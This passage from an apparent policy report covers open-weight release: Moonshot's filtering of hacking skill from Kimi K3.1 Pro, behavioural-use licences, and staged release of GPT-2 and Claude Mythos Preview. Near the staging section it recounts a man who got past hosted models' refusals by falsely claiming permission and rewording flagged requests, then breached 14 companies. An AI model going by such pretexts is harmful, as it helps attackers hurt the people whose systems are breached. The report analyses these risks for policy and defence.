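Three attempts is also a low limit for someone attacking a copy of a program in private. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would solve about 94% of the tasks in five attempts, more than the unfiltered version solved in three. The real figure would be lower because attempts are not independent, but more attempts could still make up for some of the ability lost to filtering.

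### How far outsiders can check the result

Moonshot did not publish the test, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) noted at the launch that the results had not been independently verified. Other researchers can now test the released weights, but they cannot measure the effect of the removals without the unfiltered version.

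A model can also look much more capable on one test than on another. K3 solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government institutes, found that the same model achieved full control in none of 41 tasks on another test, ExploitBench. Moonshot's figures are therefore more useful for comparing models on its own test than for judging how dangerous any of them is.

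The released K3.1 Pro was still very capable at hacking after the removals, as the British institute's later tests showed. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Anthropic's closed model from June 2026 on three simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. No open-weight model had reached this level before, though neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

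The launch post also did not say whether further training restores the missing skill, which is the most important question for an open-weight release. It might, because K3.1 Pro started from K3 and the removals could not affect what K3 had already learned. The model also kept the general programming ability that hacking depends on. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the beginning and then attacked the resulting model, so their evidence that filtering lasts does not apply to Moonshot's model.

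Restoring the skill would be expensive. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Few groups can retrain a model of that size, but only one would need to do so and share its copy for others to have the skill too. Moonshot could have settled much of the question by giving the filtered and unfiltered versions the same hacking training and reporting whether the gap between them closed.

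### Whether Moonshot met its own aim

In a statement quoted by AsiaOne, Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", meaning the best that any model can do, including closed ones. It said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's finding broadly fits this claim, since Claude Mythos 5 was about four months old when K3.1 Pro came out.

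The same statement would probably have been true of the unfiltered model if closed models were far enough ahead, so it does not explain how much Moonshot removed. Comparing the model with other open models may be more informative. On Moonshot's test, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, and the released version scored slightly below it. If those scores are right, someone who wanted an open model for attacking software gained little from the release, at least on this kind of task.

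An open model being less capable than closed models is a weaker reassurance, because the developers of closed models can still monitor users. Moonshot also argued that capability should spread gradually and that open models help defenders, for example by letting them check old software that rarely gets a security review. Helping defenders is a fair reason to release the model, but it also counts against filtering, because defenders may need a working attack to find out whether a flaw is serious.

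Moonshot released the weights in early November, as planned. It deserves credit for publishing the comparison, because otherwise nobody would know how little the removals had changed. Other developers could report the same figures for their own models, preferably with the number of tasks and the results after retraining.

### What behavioural-use licences forbid

A developer can also change the licence instead of the model. A behavioural-use licence permits reuse but forbids listed harmful uses. For example, the licence for BLOOM, a language model that the BigScience research project released in 2022, forbids uses such as impersonating people without their consent, giving medical advice, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who shares an adapted version of BLOOM must pass on the same restrictions. Meta attaches a similar list of forbidden uses to its Llama models.

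These licences are common. McDuff and colleagues counted about 40,000 software and model repositories that used one at the end of 2023. But many models come with no licence terms, according to the count cited by White and colleagues. Tse and colleagues report that people who upload adapted versions of models do not reliably keep the original limits on use. Someone who downloads an adapted version may never learn that the limits existed.

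### Who can enforce them

Usually only the developer who granted the licence can enforce it. A woman who appears in a sexual deepfake is not a party to the licence, so she would normally have to rely on other laws. To enforce the licence, the developer has to discover the misuse, identify the user and be willing to pay for a lawsuit, perhaps in another country. A small open-source project is unlikely to do any of this. Many places have also not settled whether copyright protects weights, because a computer calculates them. If it does not, the developer may have to rely on contract law, which is difficult to use against someone who got the file from a third party and never agreed to the licence.

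Hosting platforms can act more easily by removing a model or closing an account. But they can only see what people upload, not how people use a model on their own computers.

A behavioural-use licence will probably deter a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it will do little to deter a fraudster who is already breaking the law. These licences are therefore most useful against harmful uses that are legal, such as selling crime predictions in a country that permits them. They add little protection against biological weapons or hacking, which are already crimes nearly everywhere, so a developer should not count a licence as a safeguard when deciding whether to publish a model that could help with either.

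### The objection that they are not open source

A model under a behavioural-use licence is not open source in the strict sense, because the Open Source AI Definition requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose. Some of the dispute over calling such models open source is only about the name, and a developer could settle that part by calling the model "open-weight".

The practical objections are harder to answer. A company that builds a product from ten components, each with its own list of forbidden uses, has to check all ten lists. Vague wording also discourages good uses. A hospital may not be able to tell whether software that summarises patients' notes counts as giving medical advice, and its lawyers may decide to avoid the model. The developer decides what counts as harm, and could write the list so that it also hinders competitors.

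Supporters of restrictive licence terms can argue that some developers would not release their models without them, and that a restricted model is more useful than a private one. This is a good argument when the developer is worried about businesses using the model irresponsibly. The terms are also more effective when the developer knows who has accepted them, as Google DeepMind does with the people who request AlphaFold 3's weights.

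## Releasing in stages or to selected users

A developer that is unsure whether a model is safe to publish can use staged release, which means widening access in steps, with a review between steps. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019 by publishing progressively larger versions of the model. Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 by letting a small group of organisations use the full model while it kept the weights. If something went wrong, Anthropic could end a user's access, but OpenAI could only decline to publish the next version.

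### What a stage is for

A developer may release a weaker or restricted version first to see how people use it, give defenders time to prepare, or let outsiders look for problems it has missed. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), stages have no standard length, and substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

The evidence that should decide the next step depends on the purpose.

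| Purpose | What to measure | Reason to widen access | Reason to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn from a smaller release | Misuse so far, and how much better the next version is at the harmful task | Little misuse and a small improvement | People are already causing harm that the next version would make easier |
| Give defenders time | How many serious weaknesses defenders have fixed | Most of the fixes are in use | Many weaknesses remain, and defenders are steadily fixing them |
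| Let outsiders test | What the testers find, and whether the developer's repairs survive another test | Testers with enough time and access find nothing serious | A serious problem has no working repair |

Before a stage begins, the developer should decide which results would stop it, because a strict standard is harder to set when a launch is close. Unfixed weaknesses are a good reason to wait only while attackers lack a similar model. Once attackers can download one, waiting mostly keeps the model from defenders. A smaller version is also a poor guide to a larger one if only the larger one has the dangerous ability.

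### GPT-2, from February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. It could continue a short opening for a page or more, although OpenAI usually needed a few tries to get a good sample.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. OpenAI published a paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

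When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. In May it adopted staged release and began sharing the two largest versions of the model with selected partners.

| Date in 2019 | Size of model published | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights | Published the paper and the code for generating text |
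| May | 355 million | Released samples of text from all four sizes, and part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | Published a report on the experiment and a legal agreement that others could use to share models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Released a model for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI originally gave the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI reported that, by August, four research institutions were studying the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and the unreleased full model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

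Cornell researchers showed readers news articles written by GPT-2, and 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. The researchers also asked people to rate, out of 10, the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model.

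This was a sensible use of a stage, because it compared the next release with what people already had. But that baseline moves with each release, so small increases can add up. The increase from the version OpenAI published in May was 0.84 points, more than four times the 0.19 that OpenAI cited.

OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but in August the company had estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine posts would flag 50,000 of every million. OpenAI acknowledged that its detector was not good enough to use alone and released it for others to study.

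OpenAI also watched for misuse and found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords), but "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company conceded that it could not know of every threat. It could read what people wrote publicly about GPT-2, but not what they generated with it on their own computers.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported the same day. Other organisations had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case of staged release. It had said in August that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings could change the plan. It never said how serious either would have to be, so outsiders could not tell whether the reviews between stages could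 have stopped the release.

### The objections and OpenAI's replies

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reports that academics who worked on language models mostly disliked the February decision. Many saw GPT-2 as a bigger version of a model OpenAI had already published, and the secrecy as a way to get attention. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) mentions that some suggested the company rename itself "ClosedAI". Others defended the decision, for example in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*.

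Critics continued all year to accuse OpenAI of using GPT-2 to seek publicity. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, approved of a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them. This is a good reason to make the decision publicly, since nobody can learn from an example they never hear about. But it does not show that GPT-2 was dangerous, and OpenAI could have wanted both the precedent and the attention.

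Other critics thought the delay was futile because anyone with enough money could copy the model. Howard, a founder of the teaching group fast.ai, estimated that a copy would cost about $100,000. OpenAI's previous model had needed eight processors for a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many weights, so a copy would need about 80 processors for a month. A server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour to rent, or about $5,300 a month, so ten would cost about $50,000. Howard doubled this to allow for mistakes.

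He expected a copy to take at least a couple of months, and he thought the delay was worthwhile. But he worried most about misuse by a foreign government trying to influence an election, which could easily afford $100,000. OpenAI had said from the start that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It argued that withholding the model limited who could do so first and gave the field time to discuss the consequences.

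The most practical objection was that secrecy held up research on defences. Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished a master's degree at Brown University, told MIT Technology Review that secrecy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best tools for recognising their own output. OpenAI had partly addressed this in May by publishing about 250,000 samples of text from each version, including the full model. Researchers could train a detector on these samples, but without the full model they could not fine-tune it and check whether the detector still worked. Only OpenAI and its partners could study that harder problem.

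### Grover, AI21, Leahy and the copy from Brown

For several months other teams followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face did not publish the large version of a chatbot based on GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute built Grover, a similar model that could write and detect fake news, and withheld its largest versions. AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, HAIM, to match the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. By August, when OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, but nobody had published a full-size one.

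AI21's reason shows how this restraint worked and why it was fragile. If each team releases nothing larger than the largest public model, one team that releases a larger model raises the limit for all the others.

In June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning, announced that he would publish his copy of GPT-2 on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he describes spending about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the copy, with free use of Google's processors for the training. Many people responded to his announcement, and he held the model back. According to Crootof, he did this to help establish responsible norms.

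By then Leahy had found that his copy was much worse than the original, as he reported in an *Addendum*. Keeping it private protected hardly anyone, and he regarded the decision as mostly symbolic. Announcing a release date and asking for objections was still a good procedure for an individual author, because it takes almost no effort and lets people argue while the author can still change course. The poor result suggests that copying GPT-2 took more than computing power and a published description.

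In August, Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan, two master's students with no experience of language modelling, released the weights of a better, full-size copy they had trained. Google again provided the computing. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, valued it at about $50,000, close to Howard's estimate. Their model did about as well as the original on most tests of predicting text. They had adapted Grover's code, which made OpenAI's model easier to copy even though Grover's team had withheld its own largest model.

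A model comparable to GPT-2 became public about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, and OpenAI completed its staged release more than two months after that. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was not particularly useful for a model this easy to copy but might set a precedent. The cost of copying also kept falling, and by 2024 training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost around $20 (Willison, 2024).

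### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and write working attacks better than all but the most skilled people. The company said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company offered it to defenders instead. The 11 launch partners were big technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), makers of chips or network equipment (Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

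Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It planned to offer models of this kind widely only after developing safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and to try those safeguards on a less capable model first.

One of the model's early discoveries was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an earlier Claude model.

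Fixing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself and gave these figures for high- or critical-severity flaws.

| Step | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

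The 530 reported flaws include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic said that most reports were recent, that maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that its count probably missed some patches. But it also called the low number a real problem. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked it to send reports more slowly.

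In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about 15 hacking tests and placed the model around seven months ahead of the trend. Those tests mostly measure how well a model builds an attack, so Schneier could be right about finding flaws even though Mythos Preview was well ahead at exploiting them.

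The complaint about figures is fair, though Anthropic had a reason to keep details of unpatched flaws private. Even by Anthropic's own numbers, over a third of the flaws that people checked were less serious than the model had rated them or not real. VulnCheck, a security company that compared the findings with maintainers' judgements, describes one batch that included three false alarms, one harmless bug and one confirmed vulnerability.

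In June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. It also released a public model, Claude Fable 5, but kept the new Mythos 5 for selected partners. When users ask Fable 5 about hacking, it either refuses or passes the request to a weaker model, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic led other developers of closed models only very briefly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever seen. By late June, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work was beating Mythos 5 on important tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety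 debate* (2026).

Those rivals could still restrict their own models. It mattered more to defenders when attackers would be able to download a similar model. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. It described the gap as time to prepare, and warned that the estimate did not show how soon open models would match the jump made in April.

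Comparable models took about five months to arrive. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released after a short delay. Anthropic, which published the paper, competes with Z.ai, but the timing fits AISI's estimate. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and Z.ai released one within four months.

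Five months is long enough for maintainers to fix a flaw reported in the first few weeks, since Anthropic found that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But in late May, nobody had yet checked 4,450 of the open-source flaws the model had rated as serious, and users still have to install a patch after it comes out. The lead probably protected the partners' own software much better than it protected software that depends on volunteers.

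### From a monitored service to public weights

OpenAI and Anthropic each improvised much of their procedure. Thinking Machines Lab has proposed a general procedure, in which the developer always chooses the most open option the evidence supports and uses what it learns to choose the next option. The options below come from this proposal.

| Option | What the developer can learn | What it can do if something goes wrong |
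|---|---|---|
| Monitored service | What people ask for, and which harmful requests get past the safeguards | Block requests, close accounts and repair the safeguards |
| Hosted fine-tuning | What people train the model to do, and how easily its refusals break | Reject the training data or delete the adapted model |
| Access for vetted defenders | Whether the model helps them fix weaknesses, and how fast | End a defender's access |
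| Public weights | What users report or publish | Warn people and publish a better version |

Thinking Machines Lab doesn't insist on a fixed order of release. A model that is very good at hacking might go to vetted defenders first, as Mythos Preview did. The company also points out that a model too risky to publish today may become safer to publish as defences improve. For example, if defenders have already patched the flaws that a model can find, publishing its weights helps attackers less.

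The last step, publishing the weights, is much bigger than the others. A developer learns little about what people would do with an unfiltered copy by watching customers who have to get past a filter, so it would still need to do worst-case fine-tuning before that step.

If a developer detects little misuse during a limited release, its monitoring may have failed. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a man who used two hosted models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and continued. A developer that relied on those flags would have concluded that almost nobody was misusing its model. It could get a better estimate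 by paying testers to pose as criminals and counting how many its monitors catch.

Thinking Machines Lab wants the stages to move quickly, because what defenders learn from a model goes out of date as better models appear. But moving quickly leaves less time for research, and a developer in a hurry may treat a lack of complaints as evidence of safety.

### When staging works and when it fails

Staged release works best when the developer is well ahead of its rivals and somebody can use the time to reduce the harm. Glasswing met both conditions for a few months, since software makers can repair flaws once they know about them. GPT-2 met them less well, because OpenAI's rivals were close behind and nobody could fix people's willingness to believe false news. The delay was used mostly for research and debate, which had some value but produced no defence comparable to a software patch.

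Uren argues that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on improving security. He is probably right that restrictions cannot last, given how quickly GLM-5.3 followed. But even a temporary delay can be useful, and the Glasswing partners used theirs to improve security, as Uren recommends.

A leak can end a stage early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before the planned release of its weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Any research the company had planned for the rest of that stage could no longer affect the release. Giving outside testers copies of the weights, instead of hosted access, creates more places from which the weights can leak.

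If nobody measures anything during a stage, the stage still postpones some misuse, but the developer learns nothing about the next step. OpenAI measured a good deal between GPT-2's stages. The weakness in its approach was that it had not said which results would make it stop.

A stage can also fail because it includes too few defenders. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. After the expansion, the project had about 200 partners. That number understates the benefit, because a patch from Microsoft or the Linux kernel's developers also protects users outside the project, but it doesn't protect software that a company has written for itself.

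### Who is left out

Most of Glasswing's launch partners were large American companies. Anthropic acknowledged in June that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were not well represented at first. The 150 new partners came from more than 15 countries and included organisations in those industries. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

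Choosing a few partners who can protect the most people is reasonable, but it will nearly always exclude a small hospital or a local software firm. When similar models become public, criminals can use them against those organisations too. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that the greater danger came from open models that criminals can run privately. Z.ai, however, used the exclusion of small defenders to argue for open weights. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it said open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. This is a strong objection to a long period of restricted access, although publishing the weights gives attackers the same tools.

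Choosing who gets access also has commercial effects. Early access to the best model for finding security flaws could give CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks an advantage over smaller security companies. In discussing GPT-2, Crootof similarly argued that closed publication favours large institutions, and she thought OpenAI's sharing with partners reduced that problem without removing it.

Critics of the developer may also be left out, or may keep quiet for fear of being left out. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey by Stanford researchers and others, recommends that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access after publishing unflattering results, and the board could select kinds of users the developer had not considered. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might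 eventually be the best place for large security projects like Glasswing.

Anthropic reorganised access in October 2026 but still chooses the users. Security professionals can now apply for one of three levels, and existing Glasswing partners move to a level called Specialized Access. Accepting applications is fairer to small teams that nobody would have thought to invite. Outsiders could judge how much fairer it is if Anthropic published how many applicants it rejects, what kinds of organisation they are and why it rejected them.

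## Pressure from governments, platforms and other developers

In April 2026 Anthropic decided for itself who could use Claude Mythos Preview. Two months later the US government ordered it to deny foreigners access to two newer models, and the company switched them off for everyone. Few teams face anything this drastic, but most depend on a platform to host their files, and most watch what other developers publish.

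### The 2024 advice to wait and watch

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of the risks and benefits of open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, conducted the study and received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA left developers free to keep publishing weights, but advised the government to collect evidence, measure how far open models were behind closed ones, and prepare to restrict access if the risks grew.

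NTIA acknowledged that, under this approach, evidence that a kind of model is dangerous may appear only after someone has released one, which is too late. Monitoring works better if closed models reach a dangerous ability before open models do, because officials then get some warning. The British AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. This is the kind of measurement NTIA wanted, but it leaves very little time to write and pass a law.

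### Government access before release

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the head of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order says it does not authorise any compulsory licence for publishing a model.

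This procedure suits a hosted model that the developer releases in stages. It could be more valuable for open weights, since a test can't change the outcome after they are published. But coverage depends only on a model's hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology might not be covered. And because the tests are secret, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

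Companies may also find it hard to refuse. According to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the framework voluntary in name only and says the administration reportedly finalised the details in early August but kept them secret. Large companies can ask their contacts in Washington what officials expect, but small open-weight developers probably have no such contacts.

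### What export controls can reach

Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad. They can also apply inside the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreigner may count as exporting it. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models down. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

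The legal basis was doubtful too. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, users of a hosted model receive answers but never see the weights or the code, and the Commerce Department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. The government might reply that customers can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). But the rules on giving technology to foreigners inside the country exempt finished programs, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) also said the claim that access is an export was novel.

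In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The exemption was partly realistic, because nobody can contain a file that anyone may download. But it also rewarded publication, since a company that published its weights would no longer have needed a licence to send them to a customer abroad. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

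A government could instead require a licence before publication. In the United States, this might conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

Once a model's weights are published, export controls have to target something other than the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they can still work at the right "chokepoints". Computing power is an obvious candidate. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule on the remote use of advanced chips through data centres in third countries, which it announced on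 the 15th (BIS, 2026). The rule cannot affect copies of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded, but it could make the next Chinese model harder to train.

The June controls may even have made open weights more popular. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says the episode damaged trust among AI users around the world. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

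### China's two commitments

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a policy change in Beijing could affect releases more than anything Washington does. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", then spoke of the need to "ensure security and controllability" (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Some observers took the first remark as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk, but China's regulation on generative AI requires equal emphasis on development and security. Webster thinks the government is committed to both and has not decided how to balance them.

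The Chinese government could stop a company from publishing weights, so officials evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Webster suggests several reasons they might welcome such releases. Open models put Chinese technology into use around the world and help start-ups attract investors and staff. Chinese companies are also short of chips and struggle to serve many customers while training the next model, but people who download a model supply their own computers.

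Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end China's open-release policy, because the government already monitors online activity closely and the best models need very expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. If he is right, a developer that publishes a dangerous model because it expects China to release one anyway is relying on a policy that one bad incident could change.

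### The EU ban on nudification apps

The EU's ban on nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, applies from 2 December 2026. It probably does not cover a developer who publishes only the weights of a general image model. The AI Act's prohibitions apply to placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it. Under the Act, a model is a component, and it becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

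The Act therefore clearly applies to a company that offers an undressing app, even a free one. Calling the app open source does not exempt it, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover prohibited uses. The Act is harder to apply to someone who fine-tunes a model to undress people and posts it with a program to run it, particularly a hobbyist, because the Act defines supply to the market as a commercial activity. That gap matters because Kapoor and colleagues thought cracking down on such adapted models was feasible.

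### Marketplace rules and the people who upload models

Hosting platforms can act where the law does not. GitHub and Google pressured one deepfake project into setting rules for its users, and model marketplaces have rules about the models. In *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who adapt image models and share the results, nearly all as a hobby. The researchers showed them a guideline based on the safety practices of CivitAI, a marketplace mainly for image models. The guideline prohibited models intended to depict minors, real people or illegal explicit content, and recommended ways to reduce other risks.

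All 19 recognised that models for making child sexual abuse images or realistic pictures of identifiable people could cause further harm once public. Twelve agreed that platforms must prohibit models capable of serious harm. One expected strict rules to protect platforms from lawsuits, and others thought such rules would attract more users.

Seven participants disagreed with strict policies, mainly because they couldn't be confident that their own models were safe. Every participant had started from a model that someone else had trained, and could inherit its faults without knowing. One woman had found harmful models while combining other people's work, and now tested models before using them. Another participant ran the same prompts on several models and picked the safest. The platforms gave no official method for removing harmful abilities, so people relied on their own judgement and advice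 from friends. A marketplace could do much of this checking by running a standard set of prompts on the most widely used models and publishing the results.

After release, creators usually learned that their models had been misused only if someone told them. Several thought users should be responsible for what they generated. The deepfake volunteers made the same argument, but these creators made it partly because they didn't know what their models could do.

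Vague rules caused a different problem. A man who made models for football memes thought a ban on depicting real people was too restrictive, because a joke about a player might break the same rule as a malicious fake. Participants wanted to know which training images were allowed and how to apply the rules. A platform could publish examples, but these could also help people evade the rules.

Demand created pressure in the opposite direction. One participant said that "ethics are boring" and that people made models for offensive images because audiences wanted them. Six of the 19 participants shared their models only in private groups on Discord, a chat service, where a marketplace cannot review them. Stricter rules could lead more people to do the same. Members of these groups also passed on safety advice and held one another to shared norms, so the groups are not necessarily worse, but an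 outsider who finds a harmful model there has no marketplace to complain to.

People who set out to humiliate someone are unlikely to volunteer for a study, so the interviews are better evidence about well-meaning hobbyists than about them. Kang and colleagues also noticed in pilot interviews that people seemed to give answers that made them look responsible. They tried to reduce this by mentioning common public concerns before asking about each person's own work.

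### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a free-to-download model that came close to the best American ones. The Trump administration was soon reported to be considering a ban on Chinese open models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the aim was to prevent a crippling cyberattack and preserve the American lead.

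On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". By August it had more than 270 signatories. They argued that open weights let small organisations build on advanced models, keep suppliers competing and give customers control of their data. They accepted that modified copies are difficult to trace, but thought defenders needed models as capable as those attackers use. They also argued that depending on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Tom's Hardware observed in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that the letter never mentions China.

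OpenAI's position was less clear. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Within days, OpenAI and Google had signed the letter. OpenAI's warnings and its signature are compatible, since it had told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and that it wanted a national framework for testing new models. But it had not explained how that framework would treat open weights.

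Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an Anthropic post that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, and that a foreign government could train a dangerous model in secret without publishing it. He wanted the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

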